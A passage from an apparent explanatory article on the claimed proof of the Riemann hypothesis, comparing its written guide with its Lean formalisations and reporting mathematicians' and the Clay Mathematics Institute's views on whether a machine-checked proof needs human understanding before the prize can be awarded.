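| Rubinstein's guide, November 22 | 265 pages | No, thirteen statements lack full proofs | Yes |
| Readable Lean edition, November 25 | 300,000 lines | Yes | Partly, with documentation |
| Compact Lean edition, November 25 | 76,000 lines | Yes | No |

Nobody has yet produced a complete version in ordinary mathematical prose. Alpöge says he intends to write the argument up properly, and he expects much shorter versions to follow fairly quickly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years, according to Torres. Both may be right, since the Lean code shrank by more than 99 per cent in five days but step 1 remains unexplained.

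Mathematicians want an explanation. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

The million-dollar prize for the problem may also depend on whether mathematicians understand the solution. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on December 4, calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance", but the institute expects the journey to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. It wrote its prize rules when formal verification was much less developed, but says that their underlying principles still hold and concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The checkers have dealt with correctness, but broad acceptance will require enough mathematicians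 to learn step 1 well enough to teach it.
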